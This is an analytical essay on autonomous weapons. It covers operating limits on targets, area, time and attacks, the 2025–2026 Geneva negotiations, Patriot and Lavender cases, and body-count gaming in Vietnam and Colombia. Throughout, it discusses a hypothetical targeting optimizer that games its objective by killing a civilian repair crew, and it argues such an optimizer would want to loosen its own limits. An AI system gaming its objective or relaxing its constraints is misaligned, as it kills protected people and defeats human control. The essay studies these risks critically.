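Wood is optimistic about testing. He argues that developers test weapons to find unwanted behaviour, so finding it is a reason to fix the weapon and seldom a reason to abandon the project. A drone that attacked its operator in a trial would not pass. He warns that public outcry over each failure encourages companies to hide their mistakes. If developers cannot remove a problem, officials must decide whether they can reduce the risk enough to keep the weapon or should scrap it. He accepts that testing is never really complete and that some failures will always occur.

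The opposing view is that a review can certify only behaviour that somebody thought to test, and an optimizing weapon is valuable partly because it does things nobody thought of. This is a strong argument against approving the drones for the way the commander used them. No feasible number of trials without an unlawful attack would show that the rate of such attacks was low enough, and a long search for bad plans would still leave doubt about every feature of the district that the simulator left out.

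Reviewers' inability to foresee every plan is a weaker objection to conditions, because a condition can exclude a plan that nobody has imagined. The filter that allows attacks only on listed radar trucks protects a repair crew at a substation even if the reviewer never thought of one. Some unforeseen plans may still remain. For example, the drones might learn that the radars stay silent longer if they strike a truck while a civilian technician is servicing it. The filter's 300-metre rule would stop that too, if the sensors detected the technician.

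Conditions therefore work best when they restrict what the weapon can do, and worst when they only tell the commander to be careful. A condition such as "Use only where civilian harm is unlikely" leaves that judgment to a commander who knows less about the weapon than the reviewer does. Conditions also go out of date when the software or the enemy changes, which is why Schraagen wants validation at different phases of a system's life. A continuing review would need the logs from each mission, a list of changes that automatically suspend approval, and an official with the power to stop the weapon's use.

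A careful reviewer would probably not have predicted the attack on the repair crew, but she could have written that drones with this objective may attack anyone whose work keeps a radar running. If the commander had read that sentence before launching the drones, she could not have said afterwards that this kind of attack was unforeseeable.

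## Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks

A reviewer can specify which targets, places and hours she will allow, even if she can't list every plan the drones might form. Those limits, together with a cap on the number of attacks, make up a weapon's operating envelope. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the person who operates an autonomous weapon may not know precisely which target it will strike, or when and where. An envelope reduces that uncertainty by narrowing the possible targets, places and times, but doesn't remove it.

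### Counting the options

Suppose planners divide the district into 100 map cells and the day into 24 hourly slots, and the drones can recognise five classes of target: radar trucks, supply lorries, radio masts, substations and people. Each combination of cell, class and hour is one possible engagement, so there are 100 × 5 × 24 = 12,000 in a day. If the commander allows attacks only on radar trucks, in four cells and during two of the hourly slots, 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 remain.

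Before launch, a lawyer with a map could check what else is likely to be in each cell at the hour of each of eight engagements. Nobody would do that for 12,000. The difference is much larger for plans that combine attacks, as the plan to kill the repair crew did, because eight engagements form 28 pairs and 12,000 form about 72 million.

A cap of one attack per mission rules out pairs of attacks only if it applies to the whole group. If each drone may attack once, one can destroy the substation and another can kill the crew. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari writes that the parts of a networked system that find, confirm and attack a target may change with the circumstances, so it may not be possible to say in advance what the weapon consists of. A limit on one aircraft may then restrict the network very little.

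The number of permitted engagements is also only a rough guide to safety. Taking people and substations off the target list leaves 60% of the engagements but forbids both steps of the plan in every cell at every hour. Cutting the area to four cells removes 96% of the engagements but does not protect the crew if the substation is in one of those cells.

A time limit can also remove the incentive to kill the crew, as in the four-hour trial missions, but only if the drones stop earning points when they stop attacking. If they may attack for two hours but earn points for silence during the rest of the week, killing a crew that arrives early still raises their score.

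### What can go wrong inside the limits

Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks don't make the drones any better at recognising what they attack. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying only civilians. A weapon whose criteria include that bus may strike it after it has regained its protection from attack. In the radar case, a weather service might park a radar lorry in one of the four cells, and the radar's signal might match the drones' criteria.

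Suppose one in every 100 objects that match the criteria is protected, and the errors are independent. The chance of hitting at least one protected object is then 7.7% with eight attacks and 2% with two. A cap on the number of attacks matters even more if the errors are not independent. If the weather service owns ten identical lorries, drones that mistake one for a military radar will probably make the same mistake with the others, and a cap of two attacks stops them after the second.

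Limits on area restrict where a weapon strikes, but the damage may spread beyond that area. If a commander allows attacks on substations, for example, a substation inside the permitted area might supply a hospital outside it.

Tight limits reduce flexibility, which was the reason for sending autonomous drones. Radar trucks move, and a truck that is equally likely to be in any of the 100 cells will be in one of the four permitted cells 4% of the time. If the commander knows which cells the trucks will be in, she has less need of a weapon that searches for them. The limit on time may not hinder her much, because she can schedule her flights for the two permitted hours. The limit on area hinders her more, because a radar outside the permitted cells may still detect her aircraft.

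### How existing weapons are limited

The design of many weapons in service tightly limits what they can attack, where and for how long. The Phalanx gun, which many warships carry for close defence, tracks fast objects approaching the ship and, in its automatic mode, fires at those that fit its criteria. It is effective only within a mile or so, its magazine holds enough ammunition for roughly 20 seconds of firing, and the crew can turn the automatic mode off.

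The Israeli-made Harpy is closer to the drones in the radar case. It is an anti-radiation loitering munition that circles over an area its operators have chosen, detects radar signals, and dives onto a source that matches its stored list. It can stay in the air for hours, and the area may be inland with civilians nearby, so its limits on time and area are looser than the gun's. But it can attack only once, because it destroys itself, and it can't attack a substation or a repair crew, since neither emits a radar signal.

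Physical limits such as range are hard to get around. A gun that reaches a mile can't hit a power station ten miles away, whatever its software. The drones could reach the whole district, so only their software would limit them to four cells. An engineer could change that limit in a minute, and a navigation error could take a drone outside those cells.

### The ICRC's proposals

The ICRC wants a treaty that sets two of these limits for everyone. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and those whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians and wounded or surrendering soldiers. The treaty would also restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars.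 A bus or a substation can become a military objective only through its use, purpose or location, and these may change between launch and strike.

These rules would make both steps of the drones' plan unlawful, whether or not the substation was a lawful target that day. A civilian technician working on a radar truck would still be at risk. The rules would also forbid some attacks that the law now allows, which is one reason states with advanced weapons resist them.

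### The Geneva texts

States have debated limits on autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. By 2023, the treaty's group of experts had agreed that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

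GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's provisional draft of December 2025, was more detailed. Under it, states should ensure that the people responsible for a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, including by restricting "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" the weapon could undertake alone. The draft also prohibited the use of any weapon whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as the law requires. The commander's launch would almost certainly have broken that rule.

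The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. Paragraph 25, which EJIL: Talk! quotes, describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". Two articles describe what happened to the limits: *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), in the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, summarizes the adopted measures, and *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), in the South Korean magazine 한겨레21, compares the report with a June draft.

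| Measure | December 2025 draft | Adopted report, as the two publications describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on target types, duration and area | Yes | Yes |
| Limit on the number of autonomous attacks | Yes | No |
| Ban on use if effects cannot be anticipated and limited | Yes | No |
| No significant change to mission parameters by the system alone | Yes | No |
| Legal review of significant modifications | Yes | No |
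| Ability to stop or disable the weapon | Yes | Yes, where feasible |

Human Rights Watch says that the final report no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The organization names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weaker wording.

The definition excludes attacks whose planners choose the specific targets and the timing themselves. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair recorded before the adoption that the group understood choosing a particular enemy formation as choosing specific targets, but not choosing a class of targets and letting the system pick within it. So the drones would still be autonomous weapons if the commander limited them to radar trucks in four cells for two hours, but not if she chose the trucks of one unit and the time of the attack.

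### Why states disagreed

Türkiye's delegates argued that absolute predictability is not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan's replied that a weapon still had to be predictable, though not absolutely so. Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks meet part of Türkiye's objection. A commander who allows eight engagements can name all eight, even if she can't say which of them the drones will choose. The loss of the cap on attacks and of the rule against a system changing its own mission parameters is therefore more serious than the loss of the word "predictability", because the remaining limits guarantee less without them.

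Türkiye, which opposes a binding instrument, joined the consensus on the understanding that the report created no new legal obligations and did not require constant direct human control. That afternoon it also explained how it interpreted a paragraph on mission parameters, which suggests that negotiators cut or rewrote the clause in the last few hours.

The United States objected to the ban on weapons with unpredictable effects, saying that another paragraph already limited such weapons to lawful use. Israel's objection was more substantial. According to 한겨레21, Israel argued that the law requires a reasonable estimate of harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require an attacker to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. This fairly describes how the law treats a single strike on a known target, but it fits the drones badly because the commander launched them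 before anyone had chosen a target.

In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September, Russia says that existing law applies fully and that nobody has made a convincing case for new restrictions. It accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes. Under that approach, one state could set a limit of eight engagements and another could accept 12,000, and both could claim to have kept control.

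The review conference closed early on 21 November 2026. It endorsed the September elements and gave the experts two more years to write an instrument. The Associated Press reports that states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. According to 日本時事新聞, the mandate does not contain the word "negotiate", and the experts must recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol. They work by consensus, so a single state can block a binding protocol.

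Before the conference, the United States had proposed a non-binding text, which states could update easily and apply without ratification. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted a draft protocol within a year. In October, 163 states had voted for negotiations in a United Nations committee, while the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus had voted against. According to A News, the ICRC said it "regrets" the lack of a clear and immediate negotiating mandate and renewed its call for a ban on unpredictable weapons and weapons that target people.

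### Who answers when the limits fail or change

The adopted report keeps the principle that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine, but that principle doesn't settle which person is responsible. Limits on targets, area, time and number of attacks can help identify that person, because somebody has to set each limit and a log can record who set it.

If the drones stay within the eight engagements and destroy the weather service's lorry, it is fair to ask whether the person who approved the limits checked the four cells for civilian radars, because she could have done so. If she had approved 12,000 engagements, she could not have checked them all, and the fault would lie in approving so many.

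Responsibility shifts if the drones strike outside these limits. Enemy jamming might throw off their navigation, so that they attack a truck in a cell the commander had excluded. The weapon has then failed to do what its makers said it would, and under Matthias's rule for ordinary machines, responsibility would fall on the maker. That changes if the instructions warned the commander about jamming and she launched anyway. The designers could also have made the drones hold their fire whenever their position was uncertain.

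An optimizer that can change its own limits is more troubling than one that cannot. Loosening the limits adds plans to choose from and never lowers the score of the best one, so the optimizer would always have an incentive to loosen them. If it did, the engineers and officials who let the software change its limits would bear more responsibility than a commander who had set them carefully.

In practice, people rather than the weapons themselves will probably loosen most of these limits. Doubling the number of map cells, target classes and hours raises the number of engagements from eight to 64, although each change may look modest to the officer who signs it. That officer takes on responsibility for the 56 new engagements, which the original reviewer never approved. A superior who demands more than the narrow limits can deliver shares that responsibility. Under the Pentagon's directive on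 autonomous weapons, adding four cells in the same district might not be a big enough change to need a new approval.

The commander in the radar case let her drones search a whole district for a week and gave them no list of targets. If she could have set narrower limits and still protected her aircraft, she can be blamed for not doing so, whether or not she should have foreseen the attack on the crew. If the drones did not allow narrower limits, the same criticism applies to the officials who bought and approved them.

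## Weapons in use: target signatures, malfunctions and strikes that met the criteria

Even a weapon limited to one kind of target can identify it only by a signature, a set of measurable features that stands in for the target. When such a system helps to kill the wrong people, it may have misread the signature, or it may have correctly detected it in people whom the signature should never have covered. The second possibility is closer to the radar case, because nothing in the machine is broken.

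### What stands in for a target

Many signatures are physical. The Harpy dives on sources of radar signals, and a heat-seeking missile follows a hot engine. Patriot, an American air-defence system, classifies an object by its flight profile and by whether it answers an electronic query. Developers of newer drones train the software on thousands of images until it can recognise a category such as "military truck" or "person", so nobody writes the signature down.

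A target signature can also be a pattern of behaviour, or a score that a computer calculates from many pieces of intelligence. In these cases a person usually approves the strike, so the system isn't an autonomous weapon. The lawyer Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, argues that such systems still have much in common with autonomous weapons, because both match data against a target profile stored beforehand and differ only at the stage of using force.

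Bo also explains that "accuracy" often means how well a system assigns people or objects to classes its programmers chose in advance. By this measure, a drone trained to recognise and attack ambulances could be 99% accurate even though nearly all its attacks would be crimes.

### Malfunctions, loose criteria and gaming

In a malfunction, the system departs from its specification, for example because a sensor fails or the software loses track of the system's position. With a loose criterion, the system applies its specification correctly, but the specification covers things its author never wanted to hit. In specification gaming, the system also meets its specification, but by a method it found itself.

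One way to tell malfunctions, loose target criteria and gaming apart is to ask whether a better machine would have avoided the harm. Repairing a malfunction removes the harm. Better sensors don't help with a loose criterion, because they would match the wrong object just as reliably. With gaming, a more capable machine may do more harm. If the drones in the radar case had predicted the repair crews' behaviour less accurately, they might have left the crew alone.

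### The Patriot shootings

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission and killed both men aboard. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarizes the Royal Air Force inquiry. The battery's crew were watching for ballistic missiles when their display showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They queried it electronically and got no reply. With about a minute to decide, they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed.

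The board of inquiry found that as the Tornado began its descent, it met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile in Patriot's computer. Those criteria were "very broad" because they reflected the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq. The Tornado's identification system should have answered Patriot's query, but it had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the aircrew didn't know about.

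The battery also had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and saw little of the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off from its headquarters. The crew themselves fired the missile. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but their training had taught them to engage early and trust the system.

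This kind of accident was foreseeable, even though nobody could have known in advance which aircraft would be involved. Suppose, with invented figures, that one returning aircraft in 1,000 has a failed identification system, and that one in 20 of those descends near a battery in a way that meets the criteria. Each flight then has a 1 in 20,000 chance of a false match, so 40,000 flights would produce two on average. Tightening the criteria so that a tenth as many of these aircraft met them would reduce the average to 0.2.

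On 2 April, another Patriot killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk (The Register, 2004). According to the US military, the system had mistaken his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The AI Incident Database, which reprints the article, lists the case as a misclassification followed by approval to fire. A jet flies so differently from a ballistic missile that this looks more like a tracking error than a loose target criterion, though the public evidence is thinner than for the Tornado. In 2005, a task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board criticized Patriot's largely automatic operation and called for more operator control.

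Neither shooting involved gaming. Patriot sorted objects into classes and had no score that destroying a friendly aircraft could raise.

### Signature strikes and Lavender

From about 2008, the CIA used drones in Pakistan to attack people who behaved like militants, without knowing their names. Officials called these "signature strikes". The criteria were secret, but The New York Times reported in 2012 that State Department officials joked that the CIA would mistake three men doing jumping jacks for a training camp.

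On 17 March 2011, a drone strike killed about 40 people at a gathering in Datta Khel, North Waziristan. American officials said the men had acted like militants. Residents and Pakistan's army said most were civilians, including tribal elders who had met to settle a dispute over a mine. If the residents were right, the analysts may have identified the signature correctly, since a large meeting of men, some of them armed, looks much the same from the air whether they are planning an attack or arguing about mining rights. In that case, their error was to treat the behaviour as proof of who the men were, when the law requires attackers to treat people as civilians if their status is in doubt.

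The Israeli system Lavender reportedly identified targets by a score instead of by observed behaviour. In April 2024, the magazine +972 described it based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the program rated people in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one stage marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. They also said that officers checked a sample, put the error rate at about 10%, and then often spent only about 20 seconds on each name, mainly confirming that the target was a man. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 entries were wrong.

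The Israeli military denied this account. It said it used no artificial intelligence to identify or predict who was a militant, that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts examined each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the military's records. Bo, who treats Lavender as a decision aid, notes that people who formally approve strikes may still exercise little judgment.

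If +972's account is right, the wrong entries were ordinary classification errors, and people decided to act on them. Officers had measured the error rate and accepted it. The magazine also reported that officers lowered the score needed to mark a person when commanders wanted more targets. The program's users, not the program itself, found this way to produce more targets. The pressure from commanders resembles the kill quotas armies have set for soldiers.

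### The drone in Zaporizhzhia

In *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) reported the best-documented case of an autonomous drone killing civilians for The New York Times. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Its operators had programmed the route, and its software was to choose the exact target on arrival, most likely propane tanks. The drone instead hit a wall and exploded, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. It had failed to get round a building near the station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026).

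Meduza's *A fully autonomous Russian AI drone run by an Nvidia minicomputer* (2026) gives reasons to believe that nobody was steering the drone. The drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and investigators found cheap Nvidia minicomputers inside them. Ukrainian officials say the minicomputer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so experts could read the stored terrain images and the code showing what it would attack. If it had been encrypted, they would have had little way to tell what the software was programmed to attack.

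This evidence comes from one side in the war. Reporters photographed the minicomputers in two other drones, but Meduza notes that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people doesn't appear in the Times article. Reuters could not independently verify the reported use of autonomous drones, according to the Ukrainian news site Irtafax. Mediafax's *Înaltul Comisar al ONU pentru Drepturile Omului s-a declarat îngrozit* adds that senior United Nations and Red Cross officials declined to comment on the report in August.

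If the account is accurate, the drone malfunctioned by missing its target. Had it worked, it would have exploded against propane tanks at a petrol station, possibly killing more people. Ukrainian officials told Kramer that Russia had aimed such drones at pumps and tanks as well as at military recruitment centres. Unless the station was a military objective, the law protected it. A person chose the station and trained the software on its tanks, and that choice is at least as serious as the missed turn.

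### Specification, intent and law

The cases differ in whether the system departed from its specification, whether it did what its makers or users wanted, and whether what it did was lawful.

| Case | Departed from specification? | Departed from makers' or users' intent? | Unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | No | Yes | Probably not |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Probably | Yes | Probably not |
| Datta Khel, 2011 | Apparently not | Disputed | Disputed |
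| Lavender, as +972 describes it | In about a tenth of entries | No, if officers accepted that rate | Probably, but the military denies the account |
| Zaporizhzhia, 2026 | Yes, it missed | Yes as to the wall, no as to the station | Probably, unless the station was a military objective |
| Radar case (invented) | No | Yes, if the commander wanted a lawful method | Yes |

The Patriot shootings were probably lawful because distinction and proportionality protect civilians, and a mistaken attack on one's own side is generally not a war crime.

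The Tornado shooting is the nearest real precedent for the radar case because the two match in the first two columns. Both systems did what their software specified, though nobody wanted the result. Destroying the Tornado achieved nothing for the battery, so the mistake was obvious afterward, whereas the attack on the repair crew could look like a success.

### Whether the American definitions fit

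The Department of Defense directive describes a failure as an inability "to perform as intended or designed". This wording is equally ambiguous in the Tornado and drone cases, because both systems performed as designed but not as intended. The directive's examples of causes include neither a badly chosen objective nor an overly broad target class, though the list is not meant to be complete.

UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, adopts the definition in the directive's 2012 edition and adds that a failed system may keep functioning "in a very altered way". The drones' functioning had not altered, so this doesn't describe them either. The paper also quotes AI researchers who count it as an accident when designers "specify the wrong objective function"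 and unintended, harmful behaviour emerges. This description fits the radar case much better, and the Pentagon could easily add it to the directive.

Whether an attack counts as an "unintended engagement" depends on whom commanders or operators meant to attack. The 2012 edition, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, mentioned only "human operators". Adding commanders helps in the radar case, because the officer who launched the drones may not have operated them.

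The definition plainly covers the repair crew, but it is less clear whether it covers signature strikes. The officers at Datta Khel meant to hit the men they hit, and the Patriot crew meant to hit the object on their display, so on a literal reading neither attack was unintended. The definition covers these attacks only if "targets" means what the attackers believed they were hitting, such as "militants" or a "hostile missile". That reading is more sensible, but it makes the result depend on how one describes what the attackers intended.

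It is similarly unclear whether the weapon or a person selected the target. Under the directive, a weapon is semi-autonomous only if an operator has selected a specific target group, and a general class of targets doesn't count as one. The Insider says operators directed the Zaporizhzhia drone to a specific petrol station. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine* says they sent it to an area without designating a target. On The Insider's account, an official could argue that the tanks at that station are a specific group, and that a person therefore selected the target.

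Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives a harder example. A brigade launches a swarm at a tank formation, which scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't settle whether the swarm may then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly came from that formation. A commander could say that she selected the targets if the launch succeeds, but that the machine selected them if it kills the wrong people, so officials would need to record beforehand which description applies.

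### "It did what it was told"

A manufacturer whose weapon was built as designed can reasonably argue in its defence that a strike met the criteria. If the computer applied its criteria correctly, there is no point in looking for a faulty chip, and responsibility moves towards whoever wrote the criteria and whoever accepted them for the task.

In the Tornado case, the people who set the targeting criteria may not have been the people who chose to use them in Kuwait. Broad criteria make sense for a system that may face many kinds of missile in many countries. Using them in Kuwait, where large numbers of friendly aircraft were flying home, was a separate decision that somebody could have made differently. The crew also did what they were told, since the board found that they followed their rules of engagement. This suggests that the people who wrote those rules bear some responsibility too.

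The board listed eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement, firing doctrine and aircraft routing, and the published summary names nobody as responsible. Caplin (2004), the British minister who announced the findings, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame. This fits Bo's argument that errors in automated targeting usually arise from a series of linked mistakes by people and machines, and that control is spread among programmers, data labellers and users. She therefore wants the law to hold people accountable for the errors of the whole system.

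Bo is replying to Kevin Jon Heller, a legal scholar who argues that human soldiers also kill civilians by accident without committing crimes, so autonomous weapons matter only if they widen the existing accountability gap. She answers that the existing gap is not inevitable either. She is right that looking at the whole system explains more. But a list of eight causes can leave nobody responsible unless somebody then asks who had both the authority and a good reason to change each one. That question seems answerable for the loose criteria, because tightening them required only a decision about which Iraqi missiles to expect.

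In the radar case, "it did what it was told" favours the manufacturer in the same way. The engineers who chose silent minutes as the objective, the officials who accepted it and the commander who used the weapon over an inhabited district can't rely on the phrase, because they gave the weapon its instructions. But the phrase doesn't show that any of them should have foreseen the attack on the crew.

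Saying that a weapon did what it was told is a weaker excuse when the instruction is vague. In June 2026, the Bulgarian news site Actualno relayed a New Scientist report about a test near the Ukrainian town of Bakhmut two years earlier. A Ukrainian drone maker, Oleksandr Kokhanovsky, said that ten autonomous quadcopters flew to the front with instructions to destroy whatever they met and killed two Russian soldiers. The claim is the maker's own. If it is accurate, the drones would have been following their instructions whether they attacked a soldier, a medic or a farmer, so the fact that they did what they were told would excuse nobody.

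Learned target signatures also blur the line between a malfunction and a strike that met the criteria. Suppose a drone trained to attack propane tanks dives on a white water tank outside a school. If its specification was "attack propane tanks", it malfunctioned, and the buyer will blame the maker. If its specification was "attack whatever the trained software classes as a propane tank", it worked as specified, and the maker will point out that the buyer accepted the software. After the attack, each side can pick the description that suits it. They could prevent this by agreeing in writing, before delivery, on a set of test images and a maximum error rate. That would settle who is responsible for the objects in the test images, but the two sides could still argue over an object that resembles none of them.

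### What the cases leave out

In most of these cases, the software or a person relying on it misclassified an object or a person. The Zaporizhzhia drone case adds a failure of navigation. No system in these cases compared different ways of achieving a goal and found one that its users had missed. Patriot could not infer that shooting down a particular aircraft would keep others away, and Lavender, whatever its true function, ranked or stored names and did not plan attacks. The cases are therefore good evidence that armed forces field signatures that are too broad, but they provide almost no evidence about how often a planning weapon would choose an unlawful method.

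The Tornado shooting is also better documented than the Datta Khel strike. The dead airmen belonged to an allied air force, which investigated with American help and had the wreckage and flight recorder. The people killed at Datta Khel had no such investigators, and the strike's planners kept their targeting criteria secret.

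## Body counts and other kill metrics in human warfare

None of the machines in those incidents found its own way to raise a score, but soldiers have done so when their superiors rewarded them for kills. A Colombian court has spent years determining which of those superiors are responsible.

### Vietnam

American commanders in Vietnam could not judge progress by territory because the war had no front line. They tried to kill enemy fighters faster than the enemy could replace them, and they used the number of bodies as a proxy for how much they had weakened the Viet Cong, the communist insurgents in the South.

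*The Perils of High-Powered Incentives* (Acemoglu, Fergusson and colleagues, 2020), an economic study mainly about Colombia, collects accounts of how the US military used body counts. Officers needed a high count for promotion. Many senior officers set "production quotas" for their units and compared the units using systems of debit and credit. One soldier recalled that a confirmed kill earned three days' leave at the beach. Other rewards included medals, extra beer and light duty at base.

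The easiest way to inflate the body count was to report dead civilians as enemy dead. One veteran described the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC". The rule could also change whom soldiers shot. A gunner who isn't sure whether a running figure is a guerrilla or a farmer adds one to the count by killing him in either case.

The best-known example is Operation Speedy Express, which the 9th Infantry Division, under Major General Julian Ewell, fought in the northern Mekong Delta from December 1968 to May 1969. Wikipedia's *Operation Speedy Express* gives a claimed body count of 10,889 and lists 688 individual and 60 crew-served weapons captured, or about 15 claimed dead for each weapon. *Operation SPEEDY EXPRESS Begins*, from the US government's Vietnam War Commemoration, puts American deaths at about 270, or one for every 40 enemy dead claimed, and notes that journalists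 and others later questioned how few weapons the division had captured.

Innocent explanations for the shortage of weapons would have to account for about 14 of every 15 deaths. Guerrillas may carry off a dead comrade's rifle, and a helicopter crew that kills from the air may not land to look for one. An internal Defense Department report, cited by Wikipedia, estimated that 5,000 to 7,000 of the casualties were civilians, which would be roughly half to two-thirds of the body count if it included all of them.

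Ewell's superiors received both the body count and the number of captured weapons, so any of them could have calculated the ratio. Ewell went on to a larger command, and no court tried him over the operation.

### Colombia's "false positives"

Álvaro Uribe became president of Colombia in 2002, during a long war with left-wing guerrillas, the largest group of which was the FARC. He expanded the army and strengthened its incentives to kill guerrillas. Soldiers then murdered large numbers of civilians and presented them as guerrillas killed in combat, a practice Colombians call "false positives". According to Human Rights Watch's *On Their Watch* (2015), they abducted some victims and lured others to remote places with false promises, such as offers of work. The Bogotá Post's *Army top dogs ‘knew about false positives’* (2015) adds that soldiers dressed the bodies in fatigues, and that the rewards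 on offer included cash, holidays, food and cigarettes. Human Rights Watch (2017) found an army directive confirming that rewards existed, signed by a general who commanded the army early in Uribe's presidency.

As in Vietnam, the body count was the measure of success, but soldiers gamed it more deliberately. Killing an unarmed man who had come about a job was much easier and safer than finding a guerrilla who would shoot back.

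The 2016 peace settlement between the government and the FARC provided for a court, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP). JEP (2021) counted at least 6,402 people killed in this way between 2002 and 2008. By November 2026 its judges had established when, where and how soldiers killed 2,702 of the victims, according to Radio Santa Fe's *JEP identifica a 10 generales retirados del Ejército como máximos responsables* (2026). The worst year was 2007, with 856 of these deaths. The court counted 7,961 named victims from 1990 to 2016.

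The court also checked how many reported combat kills were real. JEP (2025) examined a representative sample of 796 kills reported by 19 units on the Caribbean coast and found that 604, about 76%, were unlawful. In the Huila region, JEP (2023) found that 192 of 264 reported combat deaths, about 73%, were murders of people who were not fighting. The judges had picked these regions because the problem was severe there, so the national rate was probably lower. Still, these units' reported kills were a poor measure of success against the guerrillas, because most were murders.

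### Where the killings were most common

Acemoglu and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which an officer can put effort into killing real guerrillas or producing false ones. Local courts determine how easily he can pass off a false kill as a real one. As with a penalty in a weapon's objective, a larger reward or a smaller chance of punishment makes a false kill worthwhile more often. The model also predicts more false kills under colonels than under generals, because promotion from colonel to general is difficult and colonels therefore have more to gain.

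Acemoglu and colleagues tested these predictions on data for Colombian municipalities from 2000 to 2010, using victim counts that a Jesuit organisation compiled from local reports and the press. False positives rose sharply while the incentives were in force, from 2003 to 2008. They rose more where colonels commanded a larger share of the brigades and where courts had been weak at the start. Killings of real guerrillas fell over the same years. Acemoglu and colleagues say their estimates do not establish cause, since something else could have changed in those places at the same time. But false positives did not follow a different trend in these areas before the incentives began, and the difference disappeared after 2008, when the press exposed the killings.

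They also found that security did not discernibly improve in municipalities with a higher share of colonels, and that the courts there got worse. In their model, an officer who benefits from false kills also benefits from weakening the courts that might expose those kills, which may explain the decline. An optimizer that can loosen its own limits has a similar incentive.

Soldiers had killed civilians and reported them as guerrillas long before 2002, so the incentives did not create the practice. The JEP attributes many early cases to collusion with right-wing paramilitary groups and to officers' habit of treating peasants as guerrilla supporters. In its account, pressure for kills turned a set of regional crimes into a national one. Caracol Radio's *Mario Montoya y otros dos generales en retiro no aceptaron responsabilidad* (2026) reports that the court found different criminal practices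 that spread through different regions with contributions from senior commanders, rather than a single central criminal organisation. Units under the same pressure could arrive at similar methods without an order describing them, although they probably also copied one another.

### The officers who have had to answer

Superiors had several warnings. The JEP's president, Danilo Rojas, says in NTN24's *Las víctimas aumentaron cuando la actividad de las guerrillas y paramilitares disminuía* that the number of victims grew while guerrilla and paramilitary activity was falling. In 2007, he says, more than eight people died as false positives for every victim of the FARC's military actions. The army was reporting many kills while its enemy was doing less, and that discrepancy needed explaining. There were also direct complaints, but many disciplinary inquiries were negligent, according to Óscar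 Parra, the judge who led the national investigation. He says in Caracol Radio's *Fue una práctica masiva y sistemática* (2026) that they played down complaints by treating them as part of a legal campaign to discredit the army.

The court gives defendants who tell the truth and fully admit responsibility five to eight years of restricted liberty and work that benefits the victims. Those who deny responsibility face up to 20 years in prison if convicted. Twelve retired soldiers from the La Popa battalion received restorative sentences in September 2025. Their former commander, Colonel Publio Hernán Mejía, went to trial, and in December the court sentenced him to 20 years over 72 killings, according to El Espectador's *JEP condenó al coronel (r) Publio Mejía a 20 años de prisión* (2025).

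Colonel Juan Carlos Figueroa, who also commanded the battalion, first denied responsibility for 38 killings and later admitted it. In October 2026 he was sentenced to six years and three months in a special detention centre, according to Caracol Radio's *JEP impone sanción de 6 años y 3 meses* (2026). The court also ordered the state to revoke the decorations he had received for operational results. In November, five more former officers and sergeants received restorative sentences of five to seven years for crimes with 35 victims, mostly around the town of Dabeiba. Their sentences include rebuilding roads and bridges and clearing mines, according to Infobae's *La JEP sentencia a cinco mandos del Ejército de Colombia* (2026).

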